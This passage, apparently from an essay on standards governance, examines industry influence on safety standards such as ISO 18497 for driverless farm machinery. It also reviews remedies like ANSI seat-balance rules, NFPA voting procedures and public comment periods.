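*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) then compared the limits with the studies the committee cited. The limits corresponded poorly to the levels at which workers became ill and much better to the levels already found in workplaces, so they seemed to reflect what companies could already achieve. A committee might set limits this way without bad intent, since a limit that factories can't meet may be useless in practice. But workers who believed the limits were safe were often wrong.

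Liability can push a committee toward a stricter or a weaker standard. A company that expects lawsuits may want a demanding standard, because following one makes it easier to defend itself, but it may also want the standard to match what it already sells. In farming, the accident insurer is a better check on manufacturers than liability is, because it pays for injuries and does not sell machines. Germany's farm insurer, SVLFG, takes part in the work on ISO 18497.

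Expert regulators can check industry influence only if they are willing to reject a bad text. The financial framework had 18 regulatory organisations on the public side of the partnership, but its sponsors also wanted firms to adopt AI faster. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* quotes the department's AI chief on helping institutions "move faster with AI". In Europe, one of NAM's priorities is to avoid what it considers unfounded or excessive formal objections from national governments, which suggests that governments have some power over the committees.

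The number of outsiders therefore seems to matter less than whether any of them has independent data, a reason to care about injuries, and the power to reject a weak text. Sector bodies are more likely to attract experts on a hazard, and general bodies such as JTC 21 are more likely to attract rights groups, but neither type of body guarantees an outsider with all three.

### What the farm insurer asked for

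ISO 18497 is the closest thing to a test of how industry affects an AI standard for one sector. In 2022, while the committee was revising the standard, an expert from the insurer SVLFG set out its aims in an article for KAN. SVLFG wanted manufacturers to always use certified systems to detect people. It also no longer considered it acceptable to rely solely on bumpers, which stop a machine only after it has touched somebody.

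The 2024 edition still sets no required detection rate. KAN's *Driverless* reports that workplace safety representatives still consider the international documents unsatisfactory. SVLFG took part in the discussions but did not get everything it wanted.

Two facts weaken the impression that this is industry influence. The manufacturers at VDMA and AEF's workshop also thought the standard's tests were insufficient, so they were not simply defending a text that suited them. And the safety representatives did not propose a number either. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) demands that machines detect people "sufficiently reliably", including children and people with impaired abilities. It also asks for test dummies in everyday clothing that stand, kneel and lie down. These would be real improvements, but a manufacturer could run every test with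 the right dummies and still argue about how many misses are acceptable.

KAN's members include employers, employees, the German governments and accident insurers. If a body with that membership also avoids setting a threshold, manufacturers' influence can't be the whole explanation. Another reason is probably that nobody has enough data to defend a particular figure. KAN also chose to leave technical details to standards committees and talks with manufacturers. This returns the most important decision, where to set the threshold, to the manufacturers, who have the most engineers.

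In JTC 21's dispute over quality management, the Commission could check the large companies' proposal against the AI Act. No comparable legal text covers detection rates for farm machinery, so even a vigilant regulator would find it hard to show that a committee had set the required rate too low.

### Remedies

Some organisations limit how many seats one interest can hold. ANSI, the American standards institute, says that no single interest category should have more than a third of the members of a body that writes safety standards. On a committee of 12 that needs a two-thirds majority, four manufacturers could not pass or block a text on their own. But if a fifth member is a consultant classed as independent whose main client is a manufacturer, the five could block any text. A balance rule therefore works only if members must disclose who pays them.

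The NFPA has also changed how people can take part. Members must now wait 180 days before voting at its meetings, which makes it harder to recruit a crowd for one decision. The association pays most of the travel costs of some public officials who serve on its committees, and people can read its codes online for free. It also publishes proposed changes and comments with the committee's responses, so outsiders can see who asked for a weaker requirement and why the committee agreed. They can't do this for ISO 18497.

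Sector bodies for AI use some of these methods. DIN lets anyone comment on draft standards online, so a farm worker in Germany can object to a draft without joining a committee. NIST, which writes general frameworks, accepted public comments on its cybersecurity profile for AI until 30 January 2026, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. The Treasury's announcement of the financial framework describes work by industry and regulators but no public comment period.

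KAN offers a different remedy by letting weaker groups agree on a position before they face the manufacturers. SVLFG's experts did not want to speak for workplace safety alone, so KAN brought all its members together in February 2025, along with government ministries and a university. The experts can now take one agreed position to every committee, which should cost much less than sending a separate representative from each group. It is too early to know whether ISO will change the standard in response.

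Little systematic evidence shows that any of these remedies makes products safer. American furniture provides one of the clearer examples of a stronger standard. For years, the voluntary standard for chests of drawers called for a stability test with a 50-pound weight on an open drawer. Parents whose children had died under falling furniture joined the standards work and also lobbied Congress. The main furniture makers' association opposed early versions of their bill but later supported an amended one. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that called for tests to reflect carpeted floors, loaded drawers and children weighing up to 60 pounds. The committee revised its standard early in 2023, and the consumer safety regulator made it compulsory that year. Parents on the committee had a say in the new tests, but the committee adopted those tests only after Congress had specified what they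 had to cover.
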